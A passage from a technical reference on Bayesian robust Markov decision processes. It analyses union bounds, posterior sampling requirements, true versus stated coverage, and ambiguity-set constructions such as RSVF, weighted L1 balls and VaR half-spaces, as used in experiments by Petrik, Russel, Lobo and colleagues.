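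In a chain, each new state also makes the route longer, so the penalties compound. For a chain of 100 states, each with a Beta(100, 1) posterior, the posterior mean of the start value is 0.37. Using the 5% quantile at every step gives 0.05, and using the 0.05% quantile, as the union bound requires, gives 0.0005. For the ten-state chain, the mean is 0.905, the 5% quantile gives 0.741, and the union bound's 0.5% quantile gives 0.589.

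Using the normal formula for such a posterior is risky. Lobo and colleagues test a version of their algorithm that applies the formula to every posterior, since it needs only means and covariances. For Beta(100, 1) and 1,000 states, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.952 on q, but the correct quantile is 0.906. The posterior probability that q is below 0.952 is 0.7%, about 145 times the permitted level. With 1,000 independent states like this, the probability that all the one-step inequalities hold would be below 0.1%. Theorem 3.5 doesn't cover this case, because the posterior doesn't approach a normal distribution as long as no failure has occurred.

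### How many posterior draws are needed

Without a formula for the δ/S quantile of the posterior, the algorithm has to estimate it from draws. With 1,000 states and δ = 5%, an average of one draw in 20,000 falls below the quantile, and a stable estimate needs more than one such draw.

The count ln(2/ζ)/(2η²ε²) in the chain example comes from Proposition 3.6 of Lobo and colleagues. The count depends strongly on η, the density at the quantile, because where the density is low, a small error in the tail probability moves the quantile a long way. For a normal posterior, η is 0.103/σ at the 5% level and 0.00021/σ at the 0.005% level, about 500 times lower. As states are added, η falls almost in proportion to 1/S, so the count grows almost as S².

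The normal approximation gave a far smaller count for the chain. *bayesics* (Sewell and Arakkal, 2026), a paper on a software package for Bayesian statistics, uses this approximation to choose the number of draws automatically. For 95% confidence and a permitted error ε, it requires α(1 − α)(1.96/(εη))² draws. The extra factor α reduces the count's growth from almost S² to almost S. The table compares the two counts for a normal posterior with δ = ζ = 5% and a permitted error of 0.1σ.

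| States | Draws for one in the tail | Normal approximation | Proposition 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,700 | 17,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 9,100 | 880,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 61,000 | 58 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 450,000 | 4.3 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 20 million | 250 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |

These counts are for one update. Proposition 3.7 shows that an error in the one-step quantiles can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the value function, so estimating the value function to the same accuracy takes up to 1/(1 − γ)² times as many draws, or 100 times as many at γ = 0.9. Proposition 3.8 combines this with a union bound over states, which gives a number of draws of order ln(S/ζ)/(η²ε²(1 − γ)²). This is logarithmic in S only if η stays fixed. When α is δ/S, the number of draws grows roughly as S². Each sweep takes S²A operations per draw, so the running time grows roughly as S⁴. With the normal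 approximation, it would grow as about S³.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a common sampling method in which each draw is a modification of the last. Because the draws are correlated, they contain less information than the same number of independent draws. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (2012) gives ways to calculate the simulation error of a quantile from such draws, and notes that analysts almost always leave this error out. The usual error report can mislead even for moderate quantiles. Sewell and Arakkal fitted a simple regression 500 times with standard software, which reported simulation errors of 0.0034 to 0.0047 for the posterior mean. The actual error in the 2.5% quantile, the lower end of the 95% interval, was 0.0133. A union bound over 1,000 states requires far more extreme quantiles than this.

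### The samples used in experiments

Petrik and Russell take 1,000 draws for each state and action, and their theory assumes that sampling error is negligible. Their population problem has 20 states and two actions, or 40 state-action pairs, and uses 90% confidence. Dividing the 10% error probability equally among the pairs gives 0.25% each, so on average only 2.5 of a pair's 1,000 draws lie in the tail.

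For their credible regions, the cut-off is then the third-largest distance among the draws. The posterior probability beyond it averages 3/1,001, or 0.30%, but for a single pair it could easily be between 0.06% and 0.72%. Over 40 independently sampled pairs, these errors largely average out, and the total is about 12%, compared with the theoretical limit of 10%. This sample is therefore too small to give a reliable cut-off for each pair, but it only slightly weakens the overall guarantee.

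Lobo and colleagues use smaller samples in their experiments, with 80 models in each training set for the river, the inventory and one version of the pest problem, and 800 for the other version. At level δ/S with δ = 5%, the expected number of draws in the tail is below one in all four cases, so the estimated quantile is the smallest draw. For a value function fixed in advance, the true return is below the smallest of 80 draws with probability 1/81. Summing this over the 30 inventory states bounds the probability of failure at 37%, so the union bound can't give a 95% guarantee from this sample. Lobo and colleagues compare the methods by scoring their policies on separate test models, so the comparison doesn't depend on that guarantee.

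For a fixed value function, S/δ − 1 draws could be enough to support the guarantee, because the true return is then below the smallest draw with probability exactly δ/S, averaged over possible samples. At 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, that is 19,999 draws, although the bound would vary a lot from sample to sample. In practice the algorithm needs some margin because it computes its value function from the same draws.

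With 1,000 states, five actions and every state reachable from every other, even 20,000 complete models contain 10¹¹ probabilities, which take up about 800 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Song and colleagues assume that sampling takes negligible effort compared with acting in the real environment. That is reasonable for small problems where each observation takes a day, but less so for models this large.

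### Reaching the tail with fewer draws

Importance sampling draws from a distribution that produces bad models more often, then corrects for this by weighting each draw by the posterior density divided by the sampling density. In the earlier example of Beta(100, 1) at the 0.005% level, the quantile is 0.906. If the draws come from Beta(10, 1), 37% of them fall below that quantile, and a draw q has weight 10q⁹⁰. A thousand such draws estimate the tail probability with a relative standard error of about 11%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.5 million draws to match that accuracy.

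This is harder to use in value iteration, because which models are bad depends on the current value function, the state and the action. Weighting complete models also works poorly, because the weights for all the states multiply and a few draws dominate the sample. If the posteriors are independent, the algorithm can avoid this by sampling the transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair.

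*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019), a paper on checking MCMC output, suggests using extreme-value models to improve estimates of extreme quantiles. The analyst fits a simple curve to the lowest few percent of the draws and extends it to the required level. Beta(100, 1) is an ideal case, because −ln q is exactly exponentially distributed. An analyst who knew this could use 1,000 draws to estimate its mean, and therefore the log penalty at any level, to within about 3%. Using the smallest of the 1,000 draws instead would give a log penalty about a quarter too small on average. With an unfamiliar posterior, the analyst has to assume that the fitted curve stays correct below the lowest draw. For 1,000 states and 1,000 draws, it has to stay correct down to a level 20 times rarer than the analyst can check with the sample.

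## How far does the true coverage exceed the stated one?

With α = δ/S, a pessimistic value function is valid in every state with probability at least 1 − δ. The actual probability, called the coverage, can be much higher. The stated coverage is 95% for both the water pump and the ten-state chain. For the water pump, the bounds of 1.34 and 3.76 hold simultaneously with posterior probability of about 97%. For the ten-state chain, the coverage is 99.5%. The bounds are therefore lower than the 95% guarantee requires.

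### Overlap and compensation

The proof understates the coverage in two places. First, the union bound adds up the failure probabilities of the S one-step inequalities, so it counts a model in which three of them fail three times. We call this loss overlap. Second, the domination lemma requires all S inequalities to hold, although the value bounds can all be valid when one inequality fails. We call this loss compensation, because cautious bounds in later states make up for an error in an earlier one.

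| Event | Water pump | Ten-state chain |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound's limit | 5% | 5% |
| At least one one-step inequality fails | 4.94% | 4.89% |
| At least one state's bound is too high | 2.8% | 0.51% |
| The bound at the start is too high | 0.3% | 1 in 10 trillion |

Overlap explains the small drop from the first row to the second, and compensation explains the larger drop from the second to the third. The last row is for a weaker guarantee that covers only the starting state (a good pump, or the first state of the chain).

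### Overlap between independent states

For independent states, the level α = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/S), which Song and colleagues use, removes the overlap completely. The statistician Zbyněk Šidák published this correction in 1967. But this overlap is very small. Two independent events that each have probability 0.5% happen together only once in 40,000 cases. With δ = 5%, Šidák's level is never more than 2.6% higher than δ/S, however many states there are. For 1,000 normal one-step returns, it lowers the penalty only from 3.89 to 3.88 standard deviations.

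The true coverage exceeds the stated coverage by more when the permitted error δ is large. Under the δ/S rule, the probability that at least one inequality fails approaches 1 − exp(−δ) as the number of independent states grows. This limit is 4.88% for δ = 5% and 25.9% for δ = 30%.

### Overlap between states with a common cause

Transition probabilities in different states often depend on the same unknown quantity. A hierarchical model represents this by treating each state's probabilities as draws from a common distribution whose parameters are also unknown. Data from one state then affect the estimates for the others, and the posteriors are correlated. If the common parameters are worse than expected, many one-step returns are low at once. The expected number of failed inequalities is still at most δ, but the failures occur together in fewer models, so the probability of at least one failure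 is lower.

As an extreme case, suppose that all ten states of the chain share one unknown advance probability q, with posterior Beta(100, 1). The ten inequalities then hold or fail together. They fail when q is below 0.9484, which has probability 0.5%, so the coverage is 99.5%. This is about the same as with independent states, but here overlap among the failures explains all of the excess over the stated coverage. Using the 5% quantile instead of the 0.5% quantile in every state would raise the start bound from 0.589 to 0.741, which is the exact 5% quantile of the start value. The union bound therefore causes all the unnecessary pessimism in this case.

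Most correlations are weaker. Statisticians have studied their effect on hypothesis testing. In that field, the δ/S rule is called the Bonferroni method, and the probability of at least one false rejection is the familywise error rate (FWER). *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions* (Dey, 2021) simulated normal variables with the same correlation between every pair. The table shows how often at least one variable crossed its cut-off when δ was 5%. The row for zero correlation comes from the formula for independent events.

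| Correlation | 100 variables | 500 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Dey and Bhandari (2021), in *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal*, proved that for any fixed positive correlation ρ, this probability tends to zero as variables are added. They write each variable as a shared part plus an independent part, as in a simple hierarchical model. With n variables, the cut-off grows like √(2 ln n). The independent parts have standard deviation √(1 − ρ), so the largest of them reaches only about √(1 − ρ) times the cut-off. For any variable to exceed the cut-off, the shared part has to make up the difference, which keeps growing with n while the shared part's spread stays the same.

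The convergence is slow. At correlation 0.5, Dey and Bhandari's exact expression gives roughly 1.1% for 10,000 variables and 0.5% for a million. They also give an approximation, 1 − exp(−δn^(−ρ/(1−ρ))), which is far too low at realistic sizes. For 100 variables and correlation 0.5, it gives 0.05%, compared with 2.7% in Dey's simulation.

An earlier result is more useful in practice. Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, showed that the probability is at most δ(1 − ρ) as the number of variables tends to infinity. Dey found that this bound can fail for 100 or 500 variables. But in the 100-variable column above, it is off by at most 0.15 percentage points, so it works well as a rule of thumb.

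Halving the failure probability changes the penalty only slightly, because the tails of a normal distribution are thin. For 100 normal one-step returns with correlation 0.5, a penalty of about 3.05 standard deviations would give a failure probability of exactly 5%, while the δ/S rule uses 3.29.

Posteriors for rare failures are not normal, and for them correlation may raise the true coverage much less. Suppose the loss in each state is the sum of a shared normal part and an independent exponential part with the same variance. The correlation is again 0.5, but as states are added, the probability of at least one failure under the δ/S rule tends to 4.7%, not to zero. The most extreme losses come from the independent parts, so they rarely coincide. *Asymptotics in Multiple Hypotheses Testing under Dependence* (2024) extends the study of these limits to equally correlated variables that are not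 normal.

The true coverage depends on the correlations between one-step returns, not those between the unknown parameters. For example, a strong current slows an agent that swims upstream and helps one that drifts downstream. If a policy swims upstream in some states and drifts downstream in the rest, uncertainty about the current makes the returns in the two groups of states negatively correlated. Šidák's level is still valid for jointly normal returns without negative correlations. This follows from Slepian's inequality, which Dey and Bhandari also use, because raising the correlations cannot lower the probability that all the variables stay on the safe side of their cut-offs. With negative correlations, Šidák's level can fail, but δ/S remains valid.

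Knowing only how often pairs of inequalities fail together is enough to improve on the union bound. Kounias's inequality starts with the sum of the probabilities and subtracts one event's overlaps with all the others. Dey's bounds also use overlaps between pairs, but for 100 variables with correlation 0.5, they lower the limit only from 5% to 4.6%, still far above the simulated 2.7%.

*Some Results on Generalized Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures under Dependence* (2025) extends this work to the probability of at least k failures, rather than at least one. Controlling this probability allows a higher error level per state, but the approach doesn't carry over directly to value functions. The domination lemma needs every inequality to hold, and a single failure can make the bound too high in all the states that lead to the failed one.

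Lobo and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it ignores correlations across states and actions. This limitation matters for hierarchical models. When each state and action has its own independent Dirichlet posterior, as in the pump example, there are no such correlations to exploit, and almost all the excess coverage comes from compensation.

### Compensation in the ten-state chain

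This section's calculation of the chain's coverage is original to this reference. The loss in a state is −100 ln q, where q is the probability of advancing. Under the Beta(100, 1) posterior, the loss has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it exceeds x with probability exp(−x). The VaR operator uses a loss of c = ln(1/α) in every state, which is 5.3 when α = 0.5%.

In a state with k advances to go, the true value is the product of k advance probabilities. It falls below its bound when the k losses add up to more than kc. One large loss is not enough if the others are near their average, because each of those is about 4.3 below the assumed loss. The last state has no later states to offset its error, and its bound fails with probability 0.5%. The other nine states together add only 0.014 percentage points to the probability that some bound fails. The start bound of 0.589 fails only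 if the average loss over all ten states exceeds 5.3.

Now suppose that α stays at 5% regardless of the chain's length, so that c is 3.0. Moving back from the end of the chain, the total loss minus kc is a random walk that falls by an average of 2.0 per state. Some bound fails if this walk ever rises above zero. In an endless chain, the probability σ of this is the smaller solution of

σ = exp(−c(1 − σ)).

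To see why, we can lay the losses end to end on a line and mark a point where each one ends. Because the losses are exponential, the points form a Poisson process with an average of one per unit of length. All the bounds hold if, for every k, the first kc units contain at least k points.

A player starts with one token, loses one for each stretch of length c, and gains one for each point in that stretch. The player runs out at the first state where the bound fails. A player who starts with j tokens runs out with probability σ^j, because the number of tokens has to fall by one j separate times. After the first stretch, the player who started with one token has as many tokens as the stretch had points, which is a Poisson number with mean c. Averaging σ^j over this distribution of j gives exp(−c(1 − σ)).

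For α = 5%, σ is 5.98%, and a shorter chain can only have a lower failure probability. So using the plain 5% quantile in every state gives an overall failure probability below 6.0%, even if the chain has a million states. The last state contributes 5 percentage points, the one before it adds 0.75, and the one before that adds 0.17.

To bring the overall probability down to 5%, set σ = 0.05 and solve for c. This gives c = ln(20)/0.95 = 3.153, or α = 4.27%. This level is enough for a chain of any length, whereas the union bound requires 0.5% for ten states and 0.05% for 100. The resulting bounds at the start are:

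| Method | 10 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound, α = δ/S | 0.589 | 0.0005 |
| α = 4.27% in every state | 0.730 | 0.043 |
| Posterior mean, for comparison | 0.905 | 0.37 |

The union bound causes only part of the remaining pessimism. The exact 5% quantile of the start value for ten states is 0.855, well above 0.730. Taking a quantile at every step amounts to assuming bad luck in all ten states at once, which is very unlikely when the states are independent. The bound of 0.730 fails at the start with probability about 2 in a million. Slightly more than half of the total gap between 0.855 and 0.589 comes from using δ/S instead of 4.27%. The rest comes from requiring a guarantee for every state and using the same quantile level in each.

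### When compensation is weak

The chain is a favourable case because its states are independent, every state has the same amount of data, and all the reward comes at the end, so each value depends on every later state. The skewed posterior does not help. If the losses were normal, the failure probability for an endless chain with α = 5% would be even lower, at 5.4%.

The true coverage exceeds the stated one by less when some states have much more data than others. In a chain of two states with α = 2.5%, the bound on the earlier state's value fails with probability 0.5% if both posteriors are Beta(100, 1). If the later state has ten times as much data, with posterior Beta(1000, 1), this rises to 1.9%, because the later state's bound is then so close to its likely true value that it can offset little of an error in the earlier state.

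A failed one-step inequality cannot be compensated for when nothing uncertain follows the state. Suppose an agent may be at any of ten machines, where it pulls the lever once, receives 1 with an unknown probability, and the process ends. The one-step return is the whole value, so a failed one-step inequality always means an invalid bound. If the machines' posteriors are independent and continuous, the δ/S rule with δ = 5% gives an overall failure probability of 4.89%, and only Šidák's tiny correction could improve on the rule.

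The union bound can be exactly tight. Suppose we know that at most one of the ten machines is broken. Each machine has a 0.5% probability of being broken, and every working machine always pays 1. The 0.5% quantile of each machine's value is then 1, because each machine pays 1 with probability 99.5%. The probability that at least one of these bounds is wrong is exactly 5%, because no two machines can be broken at once. If each machine had a 0.511% probability of being broken instead, Šidák's level would still allow a bound of 1, but the overall failure probability would be 5.11%.

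The number of states is therefore a poor predictor of how far the true coverage exceeds the stated level, because a long chain can have a large excess while the same number of separate one-step decisions can have almost none.

### How often the bounds failed in experiments

To test their methods, Petrik and Russell fixed a true model and simulated datasets from it. For each dataset, they computed a policy and a lower bound on its return. A violation is a dataset for which this bound exceeds the policy's true return.

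The simplest test uses a single Bellman update with one state, one action and five possible next states whose values are fixed at 1 to 5. The prior is a uniform Dirichlet distribution, and the stated confidence is 95%. Over 200 datasets of each size, RSVF, which fits its ambiguity sets to the value function, had violations about 5% of the time. Methods based on Bayesian credible regions or on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error, had none. A version based on inventory management, with a normal prior on the demand, gave almost the same violation rates.

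The 5% rate is expected from RSVF here, because the error probability doesn't need to be divided when there is only one state and action, and no compensation is needed when the next-state values are fixed. The measurement is rough, though, since ten violations in 200 datasets are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

In two full decision problems, by contrast, no robust method, including RSVF, had any violations in 100 repetitions. One was RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which an agent swims against a current. The other was a 20-state model of a growing population, where a manager decides each period whether to apply a treatment that slows the growth. Petrik and Russell conclude that even RSVF is too conservative, and they suggest ambiguity sets with other shapes and non-rectangular sets.

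Zero violations in 100 repetitions is good evidence that the true rate for RiverSwim is below about 3%. It can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one in a trillion, and it doesn't reveal the cause. Compensation is a likely one, but there are others:

- The methods divide δ among state–action pairs, not just among states.
- RSVF's final ambiguity sets have to be safe for every value function it has collected along the way, not just the last one.
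- Petrik and Russell count violations only for the return from the start. In the ten-state chain, the bound there fails billions of times less often than the bound in the last state.
- RiverSwim is a fixed problem, not a draw from the uniform prior, so the Bayesian guarantee does not predict its violation rate.

To separate these causes, it would also help to know how often at least one required one-step inequality fails and how often the bound is too high in at least one state. Petrik and Russell report neither, and Lobo and colleagues report no violation rates.

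## Why are bounds looser when they must hold for every value function?

In Petrik and Russell's single-update test, bounds from Bayesian credible regions never failed, although their stated error probability was 5%. The bounds were this loose because a credible region has to contain the true transition probabilities, so the bound holds for every value function, even though the agent computes only one. The union bound over states can't be the cause, because the problem had one state and one action, which left no error probability to split.

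### Planning for the worst model in a set

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst model in an ambiguity set. The usual picture is a game in which the agent picks actions and an imaginary opponent, "nature", picks transition probabilities from the set. For arbitrary sets this problem is NP-hard. It becomes tractable for rectangular sets, where nature chooses separately for each state and action from a set 𝒫(s, a) of next-state distributions. The robust Bellman update is then

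(T v)(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

If every 𝒫(s, a) contains the true distribution, the minimum one-step return over the set can't exceed the true one-step return. The one-step inequality then holds in every state, so by the domination lemma, the robust value function is a lower bound on the true value function. This argument works for any v, so the bound holds for all policies and all rewards at once. How loose the bound is depends on how much the distributions in each set can vary.

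### The Hoeffding set and its second union bound

The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It lies between 0 and 2, and half of it is the most by which the two can disagree about the probability of any subset of next states. For a state–action pair with n observed transitions, the Hoeffding set of Petrik and Russell contains every distribution whose L1 distance from the observed frequencies is at most

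√( (2/n) ln(SA·2^S/δ) ).

The factor SA comes from splitting δ among the state–action pairs. The factor 2^S comes from a second union bound, over subsets of next states. The L1 distance exceeds ψ only if the observed frequency of at least one subset exceeds its true probability by more than ψ/2. For a single subset, Hoeffding's inequality says this happens with probability at most exp(−nψ²/2). There are 2^S subsets, so the probability that it happens for at least one of them is at most 2^S exp(−nψ²/2). Setting this equal to δ/(SA) and solving for ψ gives the radius.

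The squared radius grows in proportion to S when S is large. Each state–action pair therefore needs a number of observations proportional to S to keep the radius constant, so the whole dataset must grow roughly as S².

The proof needs all the subsets because different value functions are vulnerable to errors in different subsets. In some problems the order of the values is known beforehand, for example when a larger inventory is never worth less than a smaller one. The worst case then only shifts probability toward lower-valued states, and Petrik and Russell show that about S subsets are enough, so S replaces 2^S in the formula. The algorithm must also keep its value functions in that order. For a single value function fixed before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the expected next value, and the formula needs no such factor.

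With 100 states, one action, 100 observations per state and δ = 5%, the Hoeffding set, which must hold for every value function, can lower the expected next value by up to 62% of the range between the values of the best and worst states. The figure falls to 25% if the ranking of the states by value is known, and to 19% if the value function is fixed in advance.

### The Bayesian credible ball

Petrik and Russell's Bayesian version centres the L1 ball on the posterior mean and chooses the smallest radius that leaves less than δ/(SA) of the posterior probability outside. An algorithm can find this radius by sampling from the posterior, sorting the samples by distance from the mean and taking the required quantile. The benefit depends on the prior. The ball gave much tighter bounds than the Hoeffding set in a test based on inventory management, with an informative prior on demand, but only slightly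 tighter bounds in RiverSwim, with a uniform prior.

Lobo and colleagues use a small example to show how loose the bound from a credible ball can be. A state leads to one of three terminal states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is Dirichlet with counts 10, 10 and 1, and the required confidence is 80%. They compute a ball of radius 0.277 from 100 posterior draws. The worst distribution in the ball gives the bad outcome a probability of about 18%, so the guaranteed return is 0.025.

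The return here is 0.25 − 1.25q, where q is the probability of the bad outcome and has the posterior Beta(1, 20). The posterior probability that the return is below 0.025 is only 1.9%, although the stated confidence would permit 20%. Most of the uncertainty is about how the remaining probability is split between the two good outcomes. The probability of each good outcome has a standard deviation of 0.106, compared with 0.045 for the bad one. The split does not affect the return, because both good outcomes are worth the same. But the ball has to be large enough to cover this uncertainty, and the same radius allows the worst-case distribution to give the bad outcome a higher probability.

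Lobo and colleagues give 0.17 as the 20% quantile of the return, but the exact quantile is 0.153. The return is at least 0.17 with a probability of only 73%, below the 80% that a 20% quantile implies. The exact quantile is still about six times the guarantee from the ball.

### One probability for all value functions, or one for each

Write p* for the true next-state distribution and p·v for the expected next value under p. A credible region at level α ensures that

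P( min over p in 𝒫 of p·v ≤ p*·v, for every v | data ) ≥ 1 − α.

Petrik and Russell point out that the proof of the lower bound works with a weaker condition:

for every v, P( min over p in 𝒫 of p·v ≤ p*·v | data ) ≥ 1 − α.

The two conditions differ only in the position of "every v". A guarantee for all states together differs from a guarantee for each state separately in the same way. Under the weaker condition, the bound can fail for each value function in a different 5% of models, so the models where it fails for at least one value function can together hold nearly all of the posterior probability.

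For example, take a normal posterior over the probabilities of ten possible next states. For any value function chosen without knowledge of the truth, the true one-step return has a 5% chance of being more than 1.64 standard deviations below its mean. About 97% of the time, someone who knew the true distribution could find a value function that makes the return fall this far short.

Bayesian agents only need a bound that holds for the value function v̂ they compute, because conditioning on the data fixes v̂. Frequentist methods usually rely on a bound that holds for every value function, since v̂ varies with the dataset.

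### RSVF

To use the weaker condition, an algorithm has to fit its ambiguity sets to v̂, but v̂ depends on the ambiguity sets. RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions") deals with this circularity by trial and error. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, published its first version. It works as follows:

1. Compute the optimal value function for the posterior mean model, and start a collection with it.
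2. For each state–action pair and each v in the collection, find g(v), the lower δ/(SA) quantile of the expected next value p·v under the posterior.
3. For each pair, find the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every v in the collection, at least one distribution with p·v ≤ g(v). A linear program does this, and it chooses the centre as well as the radius.
4. Solve the robust decision process with these balls, which gives a new value function and policy.
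5. Check whether the balls also satisfy the condition in step 3 for the new value function. If they do, stop. Otherwise add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

If the collection contains only one value function, the ball can shrink to a single point. In the three-outcome example, the distribution (0.46, 0.46, 0.08) is approximately such a point. It is almost certainly not the true distribution, but it gives the correct bound of about 0.153. The set therefore only has to contain one distribution that is bad enough for that value function, even if it excludes the true distribution.

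RSVF may never stop, because each new set of balls can produce a value function that the balls don't cover. Petrik and Russell suggest limiting the number of rounds, then using credible balls for the state–action pairs that still fail the check. Russel and Petrik suggest stopping when the RSVF value function drops below the one computed with credible balls, since RSVF then has no advantage.

In Russel and Petrik's population model, the bounds from RSVF were tighter than those from credible balls by almost a factor of two. The RSVF bounds were still too cautious, which Russel and Petrik attribute to the union bound over states, the approximate construction of the sets and rectangularity. No theorem establishes how large the improvement should be. A NeurIPS reviewer of Petrik and Russel's paper criticised its lack of a principled analysis of tightness, and Petrik and Russel themselves note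 that the choice of prior can make the benefit arbitrarily large or small.

### Changing the shape of a credible region

In *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019) still require the set to contain the true transition probabilities, but make it narrow in the direction that matters. They replace the L1 distance with a weighted sum, Σ wᵢ |pᵢ − p̄ᵢ|, where p̄ is the posterior mean. When a next state has a large weight, moving probability to or from it uses up more of the distance that the set allows.

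Behzadian and colleagues justify this with a bound on the loss relative to the percentile criterion. The loss is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest span of any ambiguity set, where the span is the greatest difference in one-step return between two distributions in the set. A set can therefore have a large volume and do little harm, provided that it is narrow along the value function. Their algorithm has four steps:

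1. Solve the decision process for the posterior mean, and note the value z of each possible transition (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state).
2. Find the radius of an unweighted credible ball at level δ/(SA).
3. Choose weights that minimise an upper bound on the span along z at this radius.
4. Recompute the radius for the new weights, so that the set again contains the truth with the required probability.

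Step 3 has a simple solution. For a weighted L1 ball, Russel and colleagues derive weights proportional to |zᵢ − λ|, where λ is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values. For an L∞ ball, which limits the largest weighted difference, the weights are proportional to the cube root of |zᵢ − λ|, and λ is the median. Behzadian and colleagues swap these two formulas. Step 4 is essential because changing the weights can move posterior probability outside the set.

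In the three-outcome example, Behzadian and colleagues give the bad outcome four times the weight of each good one, and report that this raises the guaranteed return from −0.06 for an unweighted set to 0.16. These figures come from posterior samples, and the second is too high. With exact probabilities, no ball centred on the mean can guarantee more than 0.135 here. Such a ball extends as far towards good models as towards bad ones, so some of its permitted error goes to models that are better than expected.

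### The half-space behind the VaR operator

The VaR operator doesn't construct a set, but Lobo and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a robust update with one. For a vector w of transition values, the set is

{ p : p·w ≥ VaR_α[p̃·w] },

where p̃ has the posterior distribution. This is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, restricted to valid probability distributions. The worst value of p·w in the set is exactly the quantile. The set changes whenever the value function does, and at the fixed point it becomes an ordinary rectangular ambiguity set for which the computed policy is optimal. The operator therefore finds a set that matches its own value function, as RSVF tries to do, but because it is a contraction, it always converges.

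The results below for the three-outcome example are exact, except for the first row, which uses the ball that Lobo and colleagues obtained from draws.

| Ambiguity set | Guaranteed return | Probability of a lower return |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted L1 ball | 0.025 | 1.9% |
| Best possible ball centred on the mean | 0.135 | 14% |
| Half-space | 0.153 | 20% |

Lobo and colleagues describe VaR sets as smaller than credible regions, which is misleading for a single half-space. The half-space contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α by the definition of the quantile, so it is itself a credible region, and usually a very large one. It gives a tight bound for one value function because its boundary is positioned for that function, but it is nearly useless for most others.

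### How much larger must a set for all value functions be?

The comparison of sizes makes sense if we ask what remains after intersecting the half-spaces for all value functions. With plenty of data and a normal posterior, the result is an ellipsoid that extends Φ⁻¹(1 − α) standard deviations from the centre in every direction. Lobo and colleagues prove that every credible region at the same level must extend further than this in at least one direction, by a factor of at least

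√χ²(S−1, 1−α) / Φ⁻¹(1 − α).

Here χ²(S−1, 1−α) is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. The theorem is adapted from Vishal Gupta's *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), which is about optimisation under an unknown probability distribution.

The S probabilities add up to 1, so only S − 1 of them can vary freely. Their joint error, measured in standard deviations, is a vector of S − 1 independent standard normal variables, so its squared length has a chi-squared distribution. An ellipsoid of radius √χ²(S−1, 1−α) therefore contains exactly 1 − α of the posterior. A smaller ellipsoid of the same shape contains less, so a credible region, which must contain at least 1 − α, cannot fit inside it.

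At α = 5%, the factor is 2.5 for 10 states and 6.7 for 100. But a guarantee for all states needs a smaller α, which reduces the factor. The table uses α = δ/S with δ = 5%, and gives both radii in standard deviations.

| Next states | One value function | All value functions | Ratio | Ratio at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
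| 1,000 | 3.9 | 34.4 | 8.8 | 19.9 |

The ratio falls because moving further into the tail increases the quantile of one normal variable by a larger proportion than the length of a vector with many components. The radius for VaR sets depends on the number of states when α is δ/S, as the guarantee of Lobo and colleagues requires. They also say that it doesn't, which is true only for a fixed α. In practice, credible regions use δ/(SA), which raises the ratio slightly, from 3.7 to 3.8 with 100 states and five actions.

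If the credible region is an ellipsoid of this shape, the ratio also applies to the penalty in each Bellman update. For 100 states, the union bound over states doubles the penalty, from 1.64 to 3.29 standard deviations. Requiring the bound to hold for every value function then multiplies the penalty by another 3.7. So in problems where each state can lead to many others, this requirement increases the penalty more than the union bound over states does.

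For other shapes, the theorem guarantees only that a credible region is too wide in some direction, which may not be the direction of the value function. A weighted set can be narrow in that direction and wide in others.

The S in the formula should also be the number of next states possible from a given state, not the total number of states in the problem. In the water pump and the ten-state chain, each uncertain state has only two possible successors, so there is one free probability and a credible region is an interval. The ratio is then 1.19 at α = 5%, and less at smaller α. A problem with a million states can have a ratio this small if every transition has only two possible outcomes.

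### What the experiments compare

Behzadian and colleagues test weighted sets on five problems: RiverSwim, machine replacement, a pest population, inventory management and balancing a pole on a cart. They measure how far the guaranteed return falls below the best return under the posterior mean model, as a fraction of the latter. At δ = 5%, weighting the L1 ball reduced this loss by a factor of 2.8 on average (a geometric mean). The improvement varied widely:

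| Problem | Unweighted L1 ball | Weighted L1 ball |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 |
| Pest population | 5.24 | 1.84 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cart and pole | 0.77 | 0.12 |

All these sets use δ/(SA), so the differences come from the shape of the sets, not from how the error probability is split. With frequentist sets, the average reduction was only 1.6-fold, and nearly all of it came from RiverSwim and machine replacement. The frequentist theorem doesn't cover the experiments, because it requires weights chosen independently of the data that determine the radius, and the experiments used the same data for both.

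In the earlier experiment by Russel and colleagues, weighting had a larger effect in RiverSwim, raising the guaranteed return at 95% confidence from 2,278 to 21,591. However, their printed algorithm takes the 95% quantile separately for each state–action pair and omits the division by SA described in their text. If the experiment followed the printed algorithm, the 95% confidence level doesn't apply to all pairs together.

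Lobo and colleagues compare policies instead of guarantees. They train each method on one set of posterior draws, then compute the δ-quantile of its policy's return over a separate set. Higher scores are better, and these are the averages for δ = 5%:

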